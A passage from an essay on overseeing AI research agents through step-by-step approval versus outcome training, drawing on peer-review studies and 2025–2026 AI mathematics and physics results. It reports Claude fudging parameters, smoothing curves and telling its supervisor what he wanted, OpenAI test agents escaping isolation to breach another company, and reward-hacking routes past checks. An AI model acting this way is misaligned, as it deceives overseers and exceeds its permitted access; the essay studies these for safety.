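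Wang and colleagues found that highly novel articles were less likely than others to be top-cited during their first two years or so, and pulled ahead only from the fourth. Even after 15 years, these articles were no more likely than others to reach the top 1 per cent in their own field, and all of their advantage came from citations in other fields. One example of delayed recognition, from outside the 2001 sample, is a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a slicing machine inside an electron microscope so that it could photograph the surface of a block of tissue after each thin slice was shaved off. Researchers now use the method to trace the connections between nerve cells, but the paper didn't enter the most-cited 1 per cent in biology until 2012.

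This finding is a problem for both sides of the dispute. The natural overseer for a research step is an expert in its field, and these experts gave novel work the least recognition. But an agent trained on citation counts after two years would also learn to avoid novel work. The delay in recognition also affects the grant studies, which stopped counting citations in 2013, only five years after the last grants in the data. If reviewers and early readers both undervalue novel work, early citations make reviewers look more accurate than they are.

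However, the articles are a favourable sample because all of them were published. Novel projects that reviewers stopped or that came to nothing are missing, so a novel proposal could still be a worse bet than a conventional one even though a novel published paper is a better bet. Wang and colleagues measured novelty by the journals a paper cites, while the medical-school experiment used subject terms, so a project could be novel by one measure and ordinary by the other.

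### Renewing risky grants

Panels that decide whether to renew a grant seem to prefer safe work, even after seeing several years of results. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, controlling for differences between investigators, institutions and grants.

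| Sign of risk in the grant | Drop in renewal rate | Drop in relative terms |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at the extremes, either great successes or failures | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Papers that overturn earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| A move away from the investigator's earlier research | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Topics far from what others in the field study | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

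All four measures lean the same way, which suggests a systematic preference rather than scattered mistakes. The preference is mild, since the figures imply that the safest grants won renewal a little under half the time and the riskiest about a third of the time or more. A preference of this size slows a line of work but, as in the six-choice example, excludes it only after heavy training on such decisions.

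Novelty itself was associated with higher renewal rates, the opposite of what the medical-school experiment would suggest. But the data covered only grants that had already passed one review, so they excluded proposals that a panel had rejected as too novel. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty for risk may be sensible, since a public funder has to show steady results. They suspect the penalty is too large, partly because patents cited papers from renewed risky grants more often than papers from renewed safe ones. But a risky grant had to meet a higher standard to be renewed, so the extra patent citations may reflect that stricter selection. The penalty was also sharper for new investigators, who are least able to fund a risky project from other sources.

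The records that could settle how panels treat first applications are incomplete. Outside researchers can't normally see the applications that the NIH refused, and the NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect their confidentiality. Only the average remains, and an average of 5 could mean that every reviewer was lukewarm or that half were enthusiastic and half appalled. In a proposal published by Brookings (2023), Azoulay urged the NIH to use its records of all applications to check whether the penalty already applies to first applications, and to test reforms to peer review in randomised trials.

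### Ingredients that chemists leave on the shelf

These studies all concern plans for years of work, and their findings may not apply to single experiments. A lab head judging the next experiment has just seen the result of the last one, and a mistake sets her back a day, so she should do better than a grant panel. But people make small choices quickly and by habit, without having to justify them to a committee.

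Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), chemists at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, tested habits of this kind directly in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*. They studied crystals that form when metal oxides react in hot water with an amine, a nitrogen-containing molecule that shapes the crystal as it grows. Researchers had published 5,010 such structures using 415 amines, but 17 per cent of the amines accounted for 79 per cent of the structures. The experiments in the team's own notebooks were similarly narrow. Three students had run 557 reactions over three years, almost all at pH 8 because a published recipe had used it.

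To test whether the popular amines were popular because they work, the team bought 27 popular amines and 28 that were rare in the literature or absent from it. The two groups cost about the same. For each amine, the chemists ran about ten reactions, 548 in all, with amounts and acidity drawn at random around the published recipe, within physically sensible limits. At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63 per cent) and for 21 of the 28 neglected ones (75 per cent). The difference could easily be chance, but there was no sign that popularity reflected success.

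The team then trained programs to predict which reactions would work. One set learned from 467 reactions that people had chosen, and another from 370 random reactions with the same 37 amines. On 110 new reactions, the best program trained on human choices was right 69 per cent of the time, and the best program trained on random reactions was right 79 per cent of the time. These two programs disagreed on 23 reactions. Each time, the one trained on human choices predicted failure and the other predicted success. Sixteen of the 23 reactions succeeded.

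This is the clearest measured case of a systematic error passing from people to a machine. The program was too cautious about conditions that its teachers had seldom tried, whereas scattered mistakes would have made it wrong in both directions. An agent trained on those chemists' ratings would probably have learned the same caution. But nobody had refused to approve the neglected amines. The students had picked up their choices from supervisors and published work, so removing the need for approval would have changed nothing, just as it would not have helped the scientists who classified Shechtman's pattern as twinned crystals.

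The result covers only one family of reactions, and success meant a crystal good enough to analyse, which is a modest kind of discovery. The program that learned from human choices also did slightly better in one follow-up test. For two amines where each program predicted successes that the other did not, 16 of its 20 suggestions worked, against 12 of the other program's 20. Popular choices are not always prejudices, either. Jia and colleagues point out that 36 per cent of entries in the main database of protein structures report using polyethylene glycol to make the protein crystallise, while it works 59 per cent of the time, so researchers seem to try alternatives to it more often than they should. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* describes chemists' taste for familiar conditions as a rational way to make success likely, even though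 it distorts the data that programs learn from. Sensible choices by individual chemists can therefore still keep the field returning to the same few ingredients.

The team's remedy is to list every option, remove those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and choose at random among the rest. An overseer could check such a list without judging which amines are promising.

### Forecasting the result itself

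An overseer who rates a step needs some idea of how likely each possible result is, although the step's promise also depends on other things. Several recent projects have directly measured how well people and language models make such forecasts.

*SciPredict* (2026) tests how well models and human experts predict the results of natural science experiments from a description of what the researchers did. Some models slightly outperformed the experts, but none was accurate enough to guide experiments by itself. The experts also rated how predictable each result was. They were right on 80 per cent of the questions they rated most predictable and 5 per cent of those they rated least predictable. The models were far less able to identify which of their own predictions were reliable.

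For approval, knowing which of their forecasts are unreliable may matter more than experts' accuracy. The head of the enzyme laboratory gave the freezing experiment a 1 per cent chance of leading to the answer. If she had also known that her forecasts on this subject were worth little, she could have treated 1 per cent as a guess and decided based on the experiment's low cost. A model that judged proposals in her place would be as confident in its poor forecasts as in its good ones. But 5 per cent accuracy on the hard questions also means that experts' forecasts are almost always wrong where results are most surprising. The figure doesn't show whether their errors there are systematic, with experts missing in the same direction, or vary from one expert to another.

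Forecasting which of two ideas will work better is closer to an overseer's job, because she only needs to rank them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes such a test, using 1,585 pairs of ideas from AI conference papers. As a human comparison, 25 specialists in language processing judged 45 of the pairs in groups of five, and each group spent more than 45 minutes of combined time on a prediction. At that rate, 1,000 judgements would take more than 750 hours of expert time. An agent in training may need far more than 1,000, so in practice its overseer would judge more hastily than experts do at their best.

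Models can learn this kind of judgement from records of past research. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models, with 8 billion parameters, on pairs of ideas whose results were already known. The small models then picked the better idea more often than much larger frontier models did, and part of the skill carried over to benchmarks outside language processing. Such a model could correct some of an overseer's systematic errors, because its training includes cases in which an unlikely idea won. It could also learn new errors, such as favouring ideas that exploit a flaw in a benchmark, if some past ideas won that way.

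Another problem with tests on past experiments is that a model may have already read the results. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) addresses this by collecting experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine and hiding their results until the system has made its prediction. It ranks recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 100 public tasks and 16 private ones. But like the pairs of ideas from conference papers, these tasks include only work that somebody thought worth doing. A judge can therefore score well on them while sharing the prejudices that kept other experiments from being done.

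To expose that kind of prejudice, someone has to do the work that others passed over. Testing a neglected amine took ten reactions, but testing a rejected grant takes years of funding, and hardly anyone has tried it.

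## AI-assisted research in 2025 and 2026, with and without human steering

In mathematics, an AI agent can now work on a neglected problem for a day at a cost of a few hundred dollars, and a computer can often check the answer. Physics and biology offer fewer such cases, and checking takes longer there. To judge what these results show about step-by-step approval, readers need to know who chose the question, whether anyone approved the steps, how often a person intervened, and how the answer was confirmed. Company announcements often leave out some of this information.

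### Thirty-one explorations in an hour

In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) describes a problem he had been working on for several weeks while writing a textbook. There are $m^3$ points, one for each triple of numbers from 0 to $m-1$. Three one-way links lead from each point, and each link raises a different one of the three numbers by one, going back to 0 after $m-1$. The task is to find a rule that, for every $m$ greater than 2, divides all the links into three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, had solved the case $m=3$. His friend Filip Stappers had found separate solutions for every $m$ from 4 to 16, but no general rule.

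Stappers gave the problem, in Knuth's own wording, to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He told it to write down the result of each exploration before starting the next, but did not ask to approve any of them. About an hour later, the 31st exploration produced a rule for odd $m$.

Claude began with simple formulas, which failed, and a brute-force search, which was too slow. In the 15th exploration it grouped the points into layers, so that every link leads from one layer to the next. In the 20th, it found a solution for a small case by random search within this scheme. After the 25th, Claude concluded in its notes that such searches could find individual solutions but never a general construction, and wrote "Need pure math." It came close in the 27th exploration, but in the 29th it proved that the idea behind that attempt could not work. In the 30th, it went back to the solution from the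 20th and found that the choice in each layer depended on only one of the three numbers. It turned this pattern into a rule in the 31st.

A competent overseer would probably have allowed every step, since each took minutes and most followed from the last. The old solution from the 20th exploration was a stepping stone, and Claude had played down the method behind it in its notes. Even an overseer who agreed with the notes would have had little reason to refuse another look. Training on the overseer's marks is a harder test, because the proposal to re-examine the old solution would have had to score higher than new ideas in "pure math". At five minutes per decision, 31 approvals would also have added more than two and a half hours to a one-hour project.

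Stappers intervened mainly to keep the work going. He restarted Claude when it stopped on errors, and after every two or three test programs he reminded it to record its progress. When he asked for a rule for even $m$, Claude got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run programs correctly. In a later four-hour session, it spent much of its time making the search faster instead of looking for a construction. Stappers suggested different search software, which found solutions within seconds but gave no general rule. Another of Knuth's friends then obtained a program for even $m$ from an OpenAI model, and a newer OpenAI model wrote a 14-page proof that the program works.

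Stappers tested the rule on every odd size $m$ up to 101, and Knuth proved it by hand for all odd $m$. Kim Morrison then translated Knuth's proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Knuth also showed that exactly 760 rules of the same simple kind work for all odd sizes. The search therefore had many correct answers, unlike the six-choice chain, which had only one correct sequence.

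### A physicist who had to check everything

*Vibe physics*, an essay by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz published by Anthropic, describes much closer supervision. In December 2025 Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. A number called the C-parameter describes the shape of this spray, and the standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution. Schwartz chose this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself and could check every step.

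Schwartz first asked all the leading models to produce the whole paper from a single prompt, and all of them failed. He then had three models draft plans and combine them into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude carried out the tasks, and Schwartz allowed himself only to give it written instructions, not to edit its files or paste in his own calculations. When Claude skipped tasks and crashed, he told it to do one task at a time and let him look at each summary before it continued.

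Within days Claude had written a professional-looking draft whose plots matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree with the simulations. It had also left one source of uncertainty out of an error band because the effect looked too large, and had smoothed the curve to make it look better. The formula behind all the later results was wrong too, because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system. Schwartz did not notice this error at once and needed hours to confirm it, but Claude then derived the correct formula after a short instruction.

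His difficulty was judging whether each step was correct. The plan was promising throughout and the summaries looked plausible, so he missed the errors when he reviewed the summaries one at a time. If his first impressions had been used as training rewards, the AI would have been rewarded for the smoothed curve. MONA would not prevent this, because the cheating happened within a single step.

The case also tests Byrnes's worry that supervising an agent is pointless unless the overseer's checks come close to redoing the work. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone and one to two years with a graduate student. With Claude, it took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. By his estimate, checking took far less time than doing the work himself would have, although he had picked a problem he was unusually well placed to check.

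Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. Agreement among all three was usually a good sign, but in a few places they had all missed the same terms. A panel of AI overseers can therefore share a systematic error, and adding more overseers may not expose it.

Schwartz (2026) credits Claude with all the calculations, the numerical analysis and the manuscript of *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder*, "working under physicist supervision". The paper contains a new theorem and predictions that experiments can test. Schwartz thinks that current models are creative enough but lack "taste", the sense of which paths might be fruitful before anyone has followed them. If he is right, an expert who approves steps by judging their promise in advance supplies what the models are missing. Recent mathematics gives some reason to doubt this, because experts' judgments about which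 paths were promising have sometimes been the obstacle.

### Problems that experts had misjudged

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He thought no arrangement could do much better than a carefully spaced grid, and most experts agreed. OpenAI staff asked an internal model whether Erdős was right. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning and beat a record that had stood for eight decades. OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof in May.

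Experts may have looked in the wrong place on other problems too. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so the reputation can sustain itself. He expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. A human overseer who knows a problem's reputation may systematically give low marks to proposals to work on it, including the good ones.

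But a few famous successes are weak evidence of how often such attempts work. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Companies also often don't disclose what an announced result cost or how much mathematicians steered the search through their prompts. OpenAI did say in August 2026 that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten new results, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. He also quoted a prompt from Anthropic's research on cryptography, in which the user tells the model "again" that easy findings are not wanted. The user approved no particular steps in that exchange, but repeatedly judged whether the work was ambitious enough.

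Adamczewski, of the research institute Epoch AI, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, designed a test to remove these uncertainties. Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems. From the 652 that were still open in August 2026, he selected those he thought most interesting and difficult. These became 68 conjectures. Five AI models each had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time, no internet access and no human guidance. To succeed, a model had to submit a proof or disproof that passed a computer check in Lean.

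GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes less systematic attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts, on most of the remaining conjectures, produced no solutions.

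Two of the five solutions contradicted what Erdős had expected. One concerned a conjecture from 1931, when he was 18, which he called perhaps his "first serious problem". Astra found a counterexample to it. In the other, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite network existed, and Astra proved that it cannot. Astra solved this problem in all six attempts, using three distinct arguments by Adamczewski and Bloom's count. The test accepted either a proof or a disproof, so no overseer's belief about the answer could shape the search.

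Persistence could explain much of Astra's success, so these results do not show that it has a better sense of what is promising than mathematicians do. When OpenAI released the prompt behind one of its proofs, Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was scaffolding to get the model to put in the necessary effort. An AI company also has the resources to try every problem on a list, while mathematicians have to choose how to spend their limited time.

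Low cost also makes approval easier. By Weitzman's reasoning about boxes, an attempt that costs $300 and succeeds 3 per cent of the time is worth making if a solution is worth more than 300/0.03, or $10,000. Epoch AI approved the problem and the budget, much as 3M approves a number of free hours, and Astra decided how to use the budget. The test did not show whether a mathematician would have approved Astra's individual steps.

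### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant. If each family answers one of those problems, about one problem in eleven led to a published result.

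According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most of the results came from one fixed procedure. Exceptions included work on the Riemann zeta function, where a person also edited the write-up. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

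It is also unclear who chose all the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of the work that the physicist did in Schwartz's project.

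The verification is uneven. About 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers less than 24 hours after releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Engadget says the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release confirmed the results, while International Business Times Australia says the group had not endorsed them.

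Bloom fixed his list of 68 conjectures before OpenAI's release, so it gives a partial check that does not depend on what OpenAI chose to publish. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, many of them at once in OpenAI's release. The other three quarters of the list remained open.

### What a cheap final check replaces

Nobody approved the steps in most of this work because a computer could test the final result. Astra's two solutions came from 68 attempts. If every failed attempt had produced a convincing but faulty paper, and a referee had needed a week to check each paper, finding each sound result would have taken an average of 34 weeks of expert time. Lean rejects faulty proofs automatically, so nobody needs to read them.

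Human refereeing of AI-generated proofs is laborious. The First Proof project tests AI systems on unpublished research problems that mathematicians have already solved. In its second round, 30 referees judged 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. OpenAI, which entered the earlier round, acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts later judged one of the submissions the company had been confident in to be incorrect.

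A reliable final check also makes it safer for agents to learn from outcomes. An agent that makes enzymes can earn reward by recalibrating the heating block. Similarly, an agent that writes proofs could prove a statement that merely resembles the conjecture, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or assume the conclusion. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how their checking program blocks each of these tricks. It compares the statement and every definition it uses with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and re-checks the whole proof from the beginning. The agent can tamper with the files on its own machine, but this doesn't affect the check, because the checker receives only the text of the proof.

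The check protects the verdict but doesn't restrain what the agent does before submitting. Epoch AI cut its agents off from the network during the test. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Preventing such actions is one argument for judging steps as well as results.

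Checking a proof by computer costs little, but writing the proof in a form the computer can read may cost a great deal. The natural-language disproof of the unit-distance conjecture was 18 pages long. Epoch AI notes that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. Astra may therefore have found correct arguments in some of its failed attempts without translating them before the money ran out.

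A formal proof can also be right while the paper that comes with it is misleading, so an overseer could trust the result and still learn the wrong reason for it. In September 2026 OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to a famous question about fluids, a proof that smooth three-dimensional motion can break down. The company published a written proof and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs.

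On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It released the model's output for the other two but kept this 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. Until outsiders can check the proof, their confidence in it depends on the committee's judgement.

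Even a correct, public proof may be hard to use. One of OpenAI's 722 papers was about a favourite problem of a colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, but the colleague could not understand the paper. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage", while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that those he looked at cited other people's work better, as Infobae reports. Mathematicians can build on a result they don't understand, but they will find it harder to tell which directions the result makes promising. An overseer who has to approve the next step has the same difficulty.

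### Research whose answers take longer to check

Laboratory science rarely offers a quick and definite test of a whole project. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the critic Gary Marcus responded to OpenAI's August results by warning that cancer research lacks the right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice problems that mathematics supplies. Schwartz advises students to consider experimental work because no amount of computing can tell Claude what is actually in a human cell.

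In February 2025, Google released AI co-scientist, a system built on Gemini to help researchers generate and evaluate hypotheses at scale. Schwartz thinks the successes of this and similar systems have been "a bit forced", because the developers run hundreds or thousands of trials and define the best one as interesting. This objection mostly doesn't apply to formal proofs, because a valid proof is valid no matter how many other attempts failed. But a hypothesis that looks best out of a thousand may only look best by luck, and researchers have to test it in the laboratory to find out. The mathematics results have a version of the same problem, because someone must still decide which of many correct theorems matter.

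AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and biology. A computer can run an experiment on a model quickly, but people have to decide whether the result answers the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents the research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Rerunning one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to measure a failure rate, and the researchers may favour their own approach. But the results fit Schwartz's experience that a model can complete every task on the list and still produce work that an expert will not accept.

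OpenAI's account of its own laboratory also suggests that people remain closely involved. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Humans direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (September 2026) that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The figure excludes failed tasks and doesn't separate corrections of direction from housekeeping like Stappers's reminders. A task of that length is about the size of one research step, so humans often stepped in before a single step was complete.

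Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?", that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people had made the most important judgement, that the system was worth years of work, before Claude became involved. Claude may still have contributed a useful step. Its success would then show that an agent can help with a question people have prepared, but would be little evidence of whether it can find such a question.

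A similar doubt applies to the Navier–Stokes proof. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI focused on the problem after hearing that other mathematicians were exploring similar research, and that it put 10,000 agents on it. Two of those mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this and said it had not seen their work by any means. Even on OpenAI's account, it had evidence from human judgement that the problem was promising, because it had heard that specialists were pursuing it.

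### How new the results are

Nearly all of these results are new answers to stated questions, the lowest of the three grades of discovery. Such questions can still be very hard, and the answers can be inventive. Quanta Magazine describes the unit-distance result as innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, and related techniques solved other important problems within days.

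Other results relied more on earlier work than they first seemed to. One of the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* settled an old question by combining ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Critics told Scientific American that these papers showed humans had not reached a dead end. Andreas Thom, who co-authored the 2019 paper, called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary". A competent overseer who knew both papers might well have approved the attempt to combine them, so such a result is only weak evidence that discovery needs steps nobody would approve.

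Of the late 2026 results, OpenAI's 26 October disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may come closest to changing which questions researchers in a field ask. The hypothesis, which computer scientists had long assumed to be true, sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof holds up, researchers will have to reopen questions about the speed of many computations. But people had stated the hypothesis, and the model's task was to settle it.

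No comparable test exists for choosing questions. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Schwartz mentions Mario Krenn, who develops tools that generate ideas for physics, but thinks physicists must still point language models in the right direction because the models "have no clue what an interesting problem is yet". If OpenAI's model posed some of the problems in its October release, that would be the first strong evidence against Schwartz's view in mathematics, where a model can easily try a great many questions.

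### What the systems had already learned

All these systems learned partly from outcomes, including through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. TechSpot points out that this method is harder to use where correctness is less clear-cut.

An agent with this background may need no approval, as in Epoch AI's test, or may need it constantly, as in Schwartz's project. Schwartz's project shows that an agent can contribute to useful new research while needing permission at the time of use. It also shows the weakness of combining permission with outcome training. When Schwartz pressed Claude hard on a point, it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify it.

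These successes show what outcome-trained agents can do with and without an overseer, but not how much of that ability would remain if the agents had been trained only on foresight approval, in which humans judge how promising a step is. Claude's 30th exploration, for example, returned to an old solution, perhaps partly because doing so had worked in thousands of earlier problems. Nobody has reported training a copy of such a model on approval alone and setting it to work on the same problems.

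The advantage of training an agent on outcomes rather than on human marks is likely to be greatest in formal mathematics. Clear outcomes are plentiful there, so an agent can learn to judge which steps are promising without human marks, and may come to judge better than its overseer. In the enzyme laboratory, each result takes days of bench time and may be misleading, so outcome training has much less to learn from and its advantage over an expert's marks is smaller.

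The table sets out the main cases.

| Case | Who chose the question | Approval and intervention along the way | How people checked the result | Grade of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through a grid, odd sizes (Knuth) | Knuth | Nobody approved steps; Stappers restarted Claude and reminded it to keep notes | Tests, then Knuth's proof, then Lean | Stated question |
| C-parameter calculation (Schwartz) | Schwartz | Schwartz reviewed the work task by task and corrected it for two weeks | Schwartz's own checks, with help from other models | Stated question |
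| Unit-distance conjecture (OpenAI) | Erdős posed it; OpenAI staff selected it | Staff asked the model whether Erdős was right | Mathematicians, later Lean | Stated question, with a method new to the problem |
| Erdős conjectures (Epoch AI) | Bloom | None within a fixed budget | Lean | Stated question |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | OpenAI, and possibly the model | By OpenAI's account, one prompt for nearly every paper | Lean for about 42% of main results; experts are still examining others | Mostly stated questions |
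| Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI) | OpenAI, after hearing of others' work | 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours | Lean, though the written proof differs | Stated question |
| Unpublished AI research questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | Authors of the original papers | Agents did all the engineering | The original authors, who rejected both results | None accepted |
| Enzyme system (Anthropic) | Disputed; a Copenhagen group says it had studied the system for four years | The group says it shared its findings with Claude | No cheap final check | Disputed |

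## Approving larger steps, explanations and delegated judgements

Epoch AI approved a list of conjectures and a budget, and nobody looked at the steps Astra took. Schwartz read his calculation task by task. A human was in charge in both cases, but Astra had much more freedom than Schwartz's agent. The critics claim that an agent guided only by approval makes only the choices its overseer can see are good. That claim therefore depends on how the overseer forms her judgement and how much work each judgement covers.

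### Six ways to arrive at a score

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the approval score in MONA, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. They differ mainly in how much the score depends on a step's actual results.

| How the overseer arrives at the score | What the agent can learn | What protection she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts whether the step would help her finish the task herself | Plans she could carry out | Very little |
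| She predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Plans she can follow but could not devise or carry out | She may like the expected ending without seeing how the agent would get there |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Plans the predictor understands and she does not | She has to trust the predictor's motives and its idea of success |
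| She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | Steps that work out well in her hands, expected or not | She may complete a cheat without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator and she scores the result | Anything that works in the simulator | Only cheats that the simulator leaves out go unrewarded |
| The agent finishes the task for real and she scores the step as ordinary reinforcement learning would | Anything that earns reward | All of it |

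In the enzyme laboratory, the freezing experiment was a good step that the head underrated, and recalibrating the heating block was a cheat. If she relies on her own predictions, she gives both low scores, because she expects little from freezing and sees no reason to touch the heating block.

A prediction market could raise the score for freezing. Traders in such a market buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price reflects their combined estimate of how likely the event is. Suppose the contract pays out if the next samples survive at 70 °C according to the heating block. When the agent proposes freezing, a trader who has seen other proteins clump harmlessly might buy. But a trader who notices the recalibration would buy too, because those samples will appear to survive. The head sees only that the price has gone up, and she rewards the cheat. Farquhar and colleagues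 describe the same danger in their loan task, where traders might spot the hidden clues to nationality and correctly predict a high reward. If a hired research team made the forecast instead, the head could ask how the samples would come to survive, but the team may have its own reasons for wanting a project to go ahead.

If the head finishes the work herself, she rightly credits freezing, because the sample survives when she heats it. But she would also heat samples on the recalibrated block and credit the recalibration. Farquhar and colleagues produced this failure in the loan task. They scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the language model make the loan decision. The agent learned to slant the tone of its summaries so that the copy would make the decision suggested by the applicant's nationality.

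Simulators are least useful where knowledge is missing, because a simulator that correctly predicted the effect of twenty freezing cycles would already contain what the experiment is meant to find out.

During training, Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to run a tournament or commission an entire research project before she scores a single step, as long as she doesn't use the real outcome of the agent's action. That makes delegation more promising for the strange early steps of a discovery than for routine ones, which would not justify the effort. The researchers leave it to future work to measure which of the six methods best balances safety and creativity.

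### When the overseer imagines the ending

An overseer who uses only her own foresight can still reward a multi-step cheat if she imagines the ending and likes it. Filan put this objection to Lindner, taking it from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In the example, an agent is writing a book, and its overseer reads the first paragraph and pictures the finished work. She approves because she expects it to sell well, without realising that the book she has pictured is propaganda.

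Filan concluded that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees the payoff of a cheat but not how it comes about, and so rewards the preparation for it. An overseer who can't foresee the payoff won't reward the preparation, and one who understands both the payoff and the method will disapprove. Lindner accepted the logic but, apart from prediction markets, found it hard to think of realistic cases in which someone predicts the future well and still misses that the path is bad.

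Such cases may arise in research. A head who reads "the next twenty samples will survive" knows what result to expect but may know nothing about how the agent will produce it. She can ask for the mechanism as well as the forecast, but this helps only when somebody already understands the mechanism. The agent could not have predicted the clumps when it proposed freezing.

### Longer steps and longer horizons

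The overseer can also give the agent more freedom by judging more work at once. Lindner advises choosing the largest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo. In the enzyme laboratory, no single day's work could do much harm, so the step can be as large as she can evaluate accurately. Safety may require much smaller steps for an agent with strongly superhuman abilities, and nobody knows how small.

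A related method keeps the steps short but lets some later rewards count. The agent learns to maximise

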